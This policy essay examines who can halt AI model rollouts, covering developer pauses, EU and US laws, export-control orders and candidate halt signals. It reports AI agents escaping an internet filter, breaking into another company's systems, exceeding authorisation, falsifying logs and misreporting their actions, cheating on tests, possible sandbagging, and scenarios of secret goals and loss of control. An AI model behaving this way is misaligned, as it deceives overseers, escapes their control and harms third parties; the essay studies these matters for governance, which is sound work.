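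A second pause followed a month later. On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would not resume this work until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. The company admitted that its safety case had assumed both that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

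The pause, OpenAI's second in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, lasted until October 1. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that the kill switch had failed. That failure weakens the argument from speed, because a developer that decides within minutes still needs a working stop mechanism. OpenAI has since built a central system for this, the Control Room.

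On September 28, OpenAI announced guidelines for the written safety documentation it now thinks developers should require before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as something the company was still working towards.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

The same day brought the clearest example of a developer stopping a model before public release. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had released earlier that month. OpenAI then confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

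Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, as Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One measured whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other measured whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false report may never learn that the model exceeded its instructions.

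Jain also described a trade-off. A model trained to stay strictly within its instructions may give up at the first obstacle, which Jain, quoted by Kobie, called "laziness". Someone has to choose an acceptable balance between persistence and staying within instructions. OpenAI's engineers are well placed to measure the trade-off, but engineering expertise can't settle how much unauthorised action the public should tolerate in exchange for a more persistent assistant.

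It is also unclear who made the choice. Jain explained the decision, and under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI's leadership has the final say on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but neither fact identifies who decided in this case. The bar is also hard to find in the framework. Its three tracked capabilities do not include deception or exceeding instructions. OpenAI mentions "sufficiently minimal indications" of behaviour such as deception in its list of possible safeguards, but gives no figure.

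OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The version number alone does not show whether this was the rejected model with more training or a new training run from the same base. The most useful evidence would be the new model's scores on the two evaluations its predecessor failed, along with the pass mark OpenAI used each time, because these would show whether the model had improved or the company had lowered its standard.

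### Whether outsiders can judge the record

Scientists who commented on the decision mostly approved of it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it "peculiar" that anyone would debate whether to release it. Baronchelli added that tests on a single agent cannot always predict how a group of agents will behave, and that OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

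Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, called OpenAI's decision great news but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had reached it. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Denis Newman-Griffis, a researcher in AI for health, also welcomed the decision, but thought that slowing development was beside the point and that governments should set enforceable limits. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for what looked like a unilateral decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

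In 2026, OpenAI gave up a planned launch and delayed its largest training run, and Anthropic kept its strongest model off the general market. These decisions are enough to reject the simplest criticism, that a developer will never stop when money is at stake, but they don't show how often a developer should have stopped and did not. Suppose one company develops three dangerous models and withholds all three, while another develops thirty dangerous models and withholds only three. If the 27 it releases cause no visible disaster, the two companies have the same public record.

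A stopped release can also be harder to check than a completed one. Once a model is on sale, independent researchers can test it and may find faults the developer missed. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the two evaluations on GPT-6.1 Astra unless the company gives them access. OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for major deployments, but it can redact them to protect safety or intellectual property, and it chooses which results to treat as decisive.

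The developers' strongest points, their speed and their knowledge, are good reasons for them to have the power to halt, but much weaker reasons for nobody else to have it. A trial's sponsor can stop the trial without waiting for the monitoring committee, and under the illustrative charter a chatbot company could likewise halt its product without waiting for the board. The board would make a difference only when the company wanted to continue. Developers object that outsiders who understand the system less well would then sometimes halt a safe product, depriving users of its benefits and delaying what the company could learn from its use. How often that would happen depends on the quality of the board's evidence.

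Outside assessors could improve that evidence. OpenAI's pilot, which brings four research groups inside the company, has rules on resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. If the assessors can see the pass marks as well as the scores, they could check whether the company applies them consistently, including to models it releases.

A shared standard would also make it harder for one company to change its own criteria. OpenAI has said it will work for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. The UK's AI Security Institute concluded in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. It plans to develop better practices with the companies, and these could later become formal standards. But the institute is not seeking to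 impose requirements on developers, so each company would still decide whether to follow the practices.

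## The case for giving the state the power to halt

The main argument for giving the state the power to halt is that a government can apply one rule to every company that sells in its market, including those that would never have volunteered. A company that stops its own release gives its competitors an opening, and a board whose power comes from contracts can bind only the companies that signed them. The other argument is accountability. Many of the people an AI system could harm are not its customers, so they have no contract to enforce or subscription to cancel, but they can complain to a public authority, take it to court or vote against the government that runs it.

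Jackson applied the first argument to GPT-6.1 Astra, the model whose launch OpenAI cancelled in September 2026. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic, and companies further behind, such as Google and Meta, had a strong incentive to push ahead. OpenAI's decision may have been right, but it did not bind other companies. On the day the cancellation became public, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute could test the model and publish the results, but OpenAI still decided how to respond.

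The idea of a public agency with this power is several years old. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that AI products needed a safety review before wide release, like the FDA's for drugs. He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release and be able to recall them. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences.

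Later that year the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) developed the comparison with the FDA in more detail. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and concluded that general-purpose AI models were at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and more novel. It recommended that developers be required to prove a model safe and get approval before selling it. It also recommended that regulators be able to compel developers and hosting companies to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proved harmful or insecure after release. The institute saw limits to the comparison. The FDA mostly judges a product for a narrow purpose, which a general chatbot does not have, and the cost of compliance could favour large companies.

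The FDA can also place a clinical hold on a drug trial, and the sponsor cannot then proceed until the FDA is satisfied. So a trial's monitoring committee and its sponsor both work under a regulator that can itself stop the trial.

### What the law now allows

Laws on advanced AI can require incidents to be reported, require a halt under stated conditions, or give an authority the power to impose one. Most existing laws do only the first.

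The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's guidance. Under the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider does not comply, another article of the Act lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026.

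If a provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can also make that offer binding and close the case without a recall. It would need good evidence to judge such an offer. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* describes draft rules that would let the Commission inspect a model's source code and weights.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, gives the state no comparable power. Its main requirements, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), are that developers publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California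 Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a way to shut models down, but the governor vetoed it.

SB 53 might still create a duty to stop indirectly. According to AGORA's summary of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, large developers must publish and implement their frameworks, and can face civil penalties for violations. A company that promised a pause in its framework and then carried on could be breaking the law. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI's compliance document for California already lacks the promise to halt that is in the company's Preparedness Framework.

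New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it sets a 72-hour reporting deadline (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The bill the legislature passed in 2025 also barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed this duty to stop. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments brought the law closer to California's, although New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad authority to write and enforce rules.

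Members of the public will be able to report incidents in New York too. But IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, notes that only the state can enforce the act, so people harmed by a model cannot sue under it. Relying on reports can also be too slow, because a report that met California's ordinary deadline could arrive after a rollout as quick as GPT-6 Astra's had finished.

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before its release to other trusted partners. The order specifically does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the government used export controls, an older legal power, to take two models off the market.

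| Measure | Duty to report | Duty to stop | Power to stop someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (most capable general-purpose models) | Yes | No general rule | Yes, by a request backed by fines |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Yes, within 15 days or 24 hours | Only indirectly, through the company's own framework | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, within 72 hours | No, removed before the final version | No |
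| US executive order (June 2026) | No, voluntary access only | No | No |
| US export controls | Not a reporting law for AI incidents | Only once the government issues an order | Yes, over access by foreign nationals |

Members of Congress have proposed giving the federal government this power. A July 2026 bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown in certain emergencies, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators discussed a wider power to block unsafe releases, which companies could challenge in federal court, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)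 reported that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

The advocacy group ARI (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in urging the Senate to have the government set binding standards, arguing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". But by the end of the month, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026).

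Three bills proposed by early December were more ambitious, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, called SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before every release of an advanced model.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

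On 20 March 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the payment information of a small share of subscribers. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

Besides the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. ChatGPT also produced false statements about real people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages even though its terms set a minimum of 13. OpenAI had 20 days to respond and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. It blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy the day after the order.

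In mid-April the Garante published its terms for ChatGPT's return, most of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data and let them object, even if they had never used ChatGPT. It also had to ask Italian users to confirm their age, but had until the end of September to introduce a proper age check. ChatGPT reopened in Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the block.

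The Garante could act quickly because it only had to identify probable breaches of data protection law, which already applied to OpenAI when ChatGPT launched, without proving that ChatGPT had injured anyone. This reliance on existing law also makes the order a weaker precedent for halting a model because of how it behaves, since few countries have legal limits on how many dangerous answers a model can give. The investigation was slower than the order. The Garante announced its final decision in December 2024, with a €15 million fine that OpenAI contested.

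### California's suspension of Cruise

California's system for driverless cars is much closer to staged deployment. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and full deployment. A second agency controls paid rides. In August 2023 that agency allowed Cruise, owned by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and Cruise agreed.

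On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from the company mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video at the meeting. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that poor internet connections had probably interfered in some meetings. The staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

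On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. Its two main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the DMV had in effect sent it back to the first stage. The suspension had no end date. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps to complete and said it would not restore the permits until it was satisfied. Cruise had still not regained them when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

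The separate permits gave the DMV options between doing nothing and banning Cruise from the road. The DMV also did not have to stop Cruise's rival Waymo, which kept operating under the same rules. But the DMV depended on Cruise for its evidence and, by its own account, lost ten days as a result. A regulator would need the same direct access to company logs that the illustrative charter gives the board's statistician.

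### The order against Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose AI model, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

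The directive was triggered by a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company complied but argued that a narrow gap in the safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said no developer could release a new model under that standard.

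Anthropic then repeated the tests on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could write the same exploit code. On that evidence, the reported technique gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it made the right comparison. The comparison works like the control group in a drug trial, and a regulator could make it before ordering a recall.

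On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter from the commerce secretary reported by Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

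Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. It wanted a law with a transparent process based on technical facts, and noted that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of such gaps. The scale would measure how much capability a gap adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. A legislature could then decide which score justifies a halt.

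In Italy, California and the Fable 5 case, the authorities took away something people were already using. The closest thing to a halt partway through a rollout was a less formal step in June 2026, when OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the US government's request and delayed the full launch. Sobhan quotes Altman saying that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

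### Objections and replies

Critics of state control doubt that officials know enough to use the power well. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that much of the expertise is in the industry, and proposed paying for more of it in government. It noted that in 2023 Britain's aviation regulator had more than 1,000 staff and revenue of £140 million, and its nuclear regulator around 700 staff. An approval gate also leaves the regulator less to discover for itself, because the developer must supply the proof. But the Fable 5 order suggests that having experts is not enough. The Commerce Department has its own AI testing centre, which later agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's account does not make clear whether anyone consulted the centre before the order went out.

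Governments can act quickly to halt an AI system. The Garante acted ten days after the leak, the DMV 22 days after the crash and the Commerce Department three days after the launch. None of them waited for a full investigation. Governments were slower to end a halt, and slower still to write the rules. Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks over a fault that Anthropic considered minor. A deadline for review, like the one in the illustrative charter, would limit the harm from a mistaken order.

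Political misuse is a more serious worry. Three months before the Fable 5 order, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had moved to remove Anthropic from military work, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The order may have been unrelated to that dispute, but without written reasons, outsiders could not easily tell a security decision from a punishment. A law could require published criteria and reasons, an expiry date and a quick appeal to a court. The Senate draft at least included the appeal. These protections would not stop a government determined to abuse the power, but they would make abuse easier to prove and reverse. The Fable 5 order showed that without such a law, a government can still use export controls, with fewer safeguards.

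A regulator can also become too close to the companies it supervises, a problem known as capture. It may depend on them for information, equipment and future jobs. After the Fable 5 order, for example, Anthropic promised government testers its own technical staff and a large amount of computing power. This would probably improve the tests, but the government would then rely on the company it was testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed charging developers mandatory fees, so that no company could withdraw its support after an unwelcome decision, and building up independent expertise in universities and government. The case of Credit Suisse suggests that fees alone would not give a regulator the will to act.

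The hardest objection to answer is that a developer can release a model from another country. Italy could block ChatGPT only within Italy. The United States was able to take Fable 5 offline worldwide because Anthropic is an American company. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. Even that order could not remove the capability that worried the government, because other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests.

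A government can control what companies sell in its market, and can order cloud providers and hosting sites on its territory to remove a model. A country that is home to the leading developers can do more. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with the most advanced models, so a single US law would cover all three. If foreign developers are close behind, a halt may delay a dangerous capability by only a few months. Even a short delay could be useful if, for example, software companies use it to fix flaws the model would have helped attackers find.

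## Two cases against relying on a mid-rollout halt

People who argue over who should be able to halt a rollout assume that a halt is worth the trouble. Some critics think it usually isn't, because AI causes harm through particular uses, and society can make those uses safer with or without a halt. Others think a halt comes too late, because the gravest dangers arise before the developer releases the model.

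### Harm comes from how people use a model

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for concentrating on uses. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform society. A new AI method changes little until companies build products from it and people reorganise their work around those products. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines.

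If AI spreads at anything like that speed, the regulators of medicine, banking and transport will have time to see what goes wrong in their fields and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that controlling the model would prevent much misuse. In a phishing attack, for example, a criminal gathers public facts about an employee and sends a persuasive email to steal a password. The model that writes the email has no information showing whether it is for fraud or marketing. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack, and they still work if the criminal switches to another model.

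They apply similar reasoning to a model that pursues goals nobody gave it. Organisations usually try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a dangerous system should fail early, while the damage is small. OpenAI's experience in 2026 only partly supports this. Tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra before it went on sale, but the agents that falsified their logs in July show that a system can hide its failures during a trial.

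Narayanan and Kapoor favour separate rules for each sector and policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They also think liability, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause, suits AI better than trying to identify every risk before release. Liability has limits, though, because victims may struggle to prove what caused an injury.

None of this rules out halts. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the regulation of driverless cars, where the threat of losing a licence restrained companies, and they think California's action against Cruise was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. But California suspended one company's driverless cars, so it only had to decide whether that fleet was safe on the road. A board that halts a general chatbot because of bad medical advice also delays improvements for programmers and translators.

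### What a halt withholds

Critics of precautionary regulation count those delayed improvements as a harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan take their main examples from computer security. Programs that search for software flaws have outperformed unaided experts for years, and anyone, including attackers, can download them. But defenders had better access to the systems they were testing, and the programs became standard defensive tools.

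In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. If the restrictions had lasted, nobody could have identified the online businesses that never opened. Similarly, a hospital can't know that a delayed AI model would have found the security flaw in its network.

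Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short delay can help, for instance if evaluations before release give defenders time to prepare. But they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so they would put most of the effort into protecting schools, hospitals and power grids.

They would demand a stronger justification for a restriction that acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, burdens a company that isn't directly responsible, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The order against Fable 5, which came a month later, arguably did all three. A halt under the illustrative charter's main rule would do none of them, because it would respond to dangerous answers that reviewers had already counted, apply to the product that gave them, and follow a rule the company had agreed to. The argument from withheld benefits is therefore much weaker against such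 a halt than against keeping a model off the market for what it might do.

### Harm before the rollout begins

The developer's staff may have been using the new version for months by the time the board in the illustrative charter holds its first review. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues noted in the Apollo Research study *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025).

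Stix and colleagues argue that a model may be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. Researchers sometimes work with versions that never refuse a request. An internal model may also have access to the company's code, its computing clusters and the systems for training and monitoring its successors. The company also has less reason to invest in safeguards when no customer will see the failures. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is speculation, because companies publish so little about internal use.

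This argument became less speculative in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. They harmed another company even though there was no rollout to halt.

Developers may never release some models, and a board whose powers begin at release would never examine them. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, a developer may gain more by using its best model to build the next one than by selling access to it, and secrecy also keeps competitors from catching up. One of the worst cases that Stix and colleagues describe is a model that secretly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successor, gaining access and computing power unnoticed.

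Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the danger is close. He joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026 to serve on its Safety and Security Committee, and explained why in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, while Christiano's own estimate ranged from several months to several years. After that point, each improvement could yield more and better automated researchers, which would make the next improvement faster. Christiano thinks six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the introduction of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

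Developers also train agents by rewarding results, which could teach the agents to seek power and cover their tracks. Christiano expects that people would permanently lose control of superintelligent systems built this way, and thinks most people could then die.

Christiano put the risk of such a loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that the danger rises, because if the first year passes safely, the chance of losing control in the following two is about 11%, or roughly 6% a year. He offered the numbers as a rough statement of his beliefs, without a model behind them. They also cover AI development as a whole, so they don't show how much a board at one company would help.

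But interim monitoring would have a weakness even if the estimate were much lower. In a clinical trial, a data monitoring committee protects later patients by learning from harm to earlier ones. If an AI system's first serious failure is permanent and affects everyone, a halt after that failure can't protect anyone.

### A safety case before each step

People who worry about such failures often want a safety case before every step, such as a large training run, the first use by staff, access to more of the company's systems, or a release. The illustrative charter requires one only after a halt. Monitoring lets a rollout continue until the evidence of harm crosses a threshold, whereas a safety case requires the developer to persuade a reviewer, with evidence, that a step is safe enough before it begins.

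Suppose that a company wants its new coding agent to work on the software that trains its next model. An invented safety case might have these parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can work on the training software for a month without slipping in a harmful change |
| Argument | The agent can't install its own changes, and human reviewers check every one |
| Evidence | In a trial, a copy of the agent tried to hide 200 harmful changes, and reviewers caught 196 |
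| Assumptions | The copy tried as hard as it could, and the agent has no way around the reviewers |

The reviewers caught 98% of the harmful changes. At that rate, an agent that made ten separate attempts would have about an 18% chance of getting at least one past them (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, and there is no agreed standard for doing so. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) includes the question of how much risk to accept.

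The assumptions matter as much as the numbers. OpenAI found this in September, when an agent in training reached the internet through a gap in a filter. An outside reviewer might also have missed the gap, but would have had less reason to assume the filter had none.

Stix and colleagues propose extending frontier safety frameworks to internal use. Developers would test a model for secret goals before giving it to staff, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise the decision. In late November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for legislation that include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on self-improvement, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. All of these measures could apply before a model is released to customers.

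Amodei still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees and wants developers to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

### Speed, repair and what to regulate

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption is slow fits hospitals and factories better than it fits an update to a chatbot. When a developer replaces the model behind a product with 200 million users, nobody has to buy anything or learn a new way of working, and a fault can reach every user within a day. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that criminals can also move quickly, since an attacker doesn't need an organisation to change its habits. After the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei worried that a more capable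 swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months (quoted in Downes 2026, a commentary on Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

The history of electricity can't settle how fast self-improving AI would advance. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that believers in imminent superintelligence expect perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade.

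There is some evidence of acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and that AI assistance explained 80% of the speed-up. But Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, as Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Commenting on Anthropic's own figures in September 2026, Narayanan noted that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release products only moderately faster. That comparison may understate the danger, because an AI laboratory can test many ideas on its own computers, whereas a software company has to wait for its customers.

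The two camps also differ on whether people could repair the damage. A policy of resilience depends on people still being able to fix the software, compensate the victims and change the rules after an accident, which nobody could do in Christiano's scenario.

Regulating each use makes sense if harm is local and repairable, but somebody has to check the model itself if harm can start inside a laboratory, before anyone has chosen a use. Narayanan has moved some way towards accepting this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) held that their reasoning would hold even for self-improving AI. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan had added the condition that there be no sudden break with the past, for example through self-improvement. Two months later Narayanan called fully closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI improves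 itself without human involvement, a better target for regulation than thresholds for computing power or harm.

### Which harms a board could catch

How well a mid-rollout halt works depends on the harm:

| Harm | What a mid-rollout halt can do | What the critics would use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails written with a chatbot | Little, because the criminal can use another model | Mail filters and staff training |
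| A faulty AI tool in a hospital | Stop it spreading, but the hospital can suspend the tool without halting the model | Medical regulation and liability |
| Dangerous advice to vulnerable chatbot users | Protect most users, if the board can detect the problem early | Liability and reports of harm |
| A leap in hacking ability | Limit access, though a few malicious users could already do great damage | Early access for defenders, or a safety case before release |
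| An attack by agents during training or internal use | Nothing, because no rollout has begun | A safety case before each step |
| Loss of control over self-improving AI | Nothing, if it happens inside the company | A safety case, a limit on self-improvement or a pause |

Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendations give some support to monitoring. They include adverse event reports and circuit breakers, a kind of stopping criterion that halts a system automatically once it passes a set safety threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the harmful effects of AI companions and flattering chatbots surprised most observers. A safety case written before release would probably have missed them too. A monitoring board is most useful against harms like these, and it can preserve more of a system's benefits by halting as little as possible, for example by switching off one feature or sending risky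 requests to an older model.

The board would have to start earlier to guard against the dangers that Stix and Christiano describe. It could review the safety case before staff used the model, then check at each interim look whether the case's assumptions still held. In the invented example, it could keep planting harmful changes among the agent's real work and suspend the agent if reviewers caught less than a set share of them.

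Even then the board might be too slow. If algorithms made nearly a decade's progress in six months, they would make about eight months' worth, at the old rate, in the two weeks before the charter's first review. At that pace, the board could not count on the next review to catch a problem, and would need the power to hold each step until it had finished its review.

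## Which harm signals could trigger a halt

A heart drug trial can use death as its endpoint because deaths are easy to count and everyone agrees they are bad. AI developers have no agreed equivalent. Ziosi and colleagues found little stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable models, so a monitoring board would have to choose its endpoint with little agreement to rely on.

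The pause authority could choose from five kinds of evidence. Signals that arrive sooner generally measure harm less directly. The early ones are surrogate endpoints, like the extra heartbeats that misled doctors before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial.

| Candidate | Method | Speed | Ways to game it | Is a numerical halt rule credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability scores | Test what the model can do, such as finding software flaws | Before release | Train on similar tests; the model cheats or holds back | Yes, for deciding whether to start a rollout |
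| Misbehaviour in tests | Count how often the model breaks rules in staged tasks | Before release and after each update | The model recognises the test and behaves better | Yes, for a large rise, but a low rate proves little |
| Confirmed incidents | Search logs and investigate reports | Days to months | Look less hard | Yes, for a single grave case, but not for a rate |
| Outcomes in individual users | Sample conversations and have clinicians grade them | Days to weeks | Change the definitions | Yes, with a comparison group and blind grading |
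| Social indicators | Official statistics and surveys | Months to years | Hard for one company to game | No |

### Capability scores

A capability score measures what a model can do when a tester wants it to succeed. In one Anthropic test, models have to rediscover software flaws that other people have published. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the 1,829 flaws, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

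A developer can measure this score before any customer uses the model. A board learns very little from it once the rollout begins, because the score will be the same in week six as on day one unless the developer changes the model or someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities.

A test can also become too easy to show whether a later model is more dangerous. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the model passed every task in the cybersecurity test Cybench. A harder test of attacks on the Firefox browser could still tell models apart, as Mythos Preview succeeded 84% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 15.2%. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, though its written policy did not require this.

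Models can distort their own test scores. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. A model could also do badly on purpose, which would be worse for a halt rule because the score would stay below the threshold.

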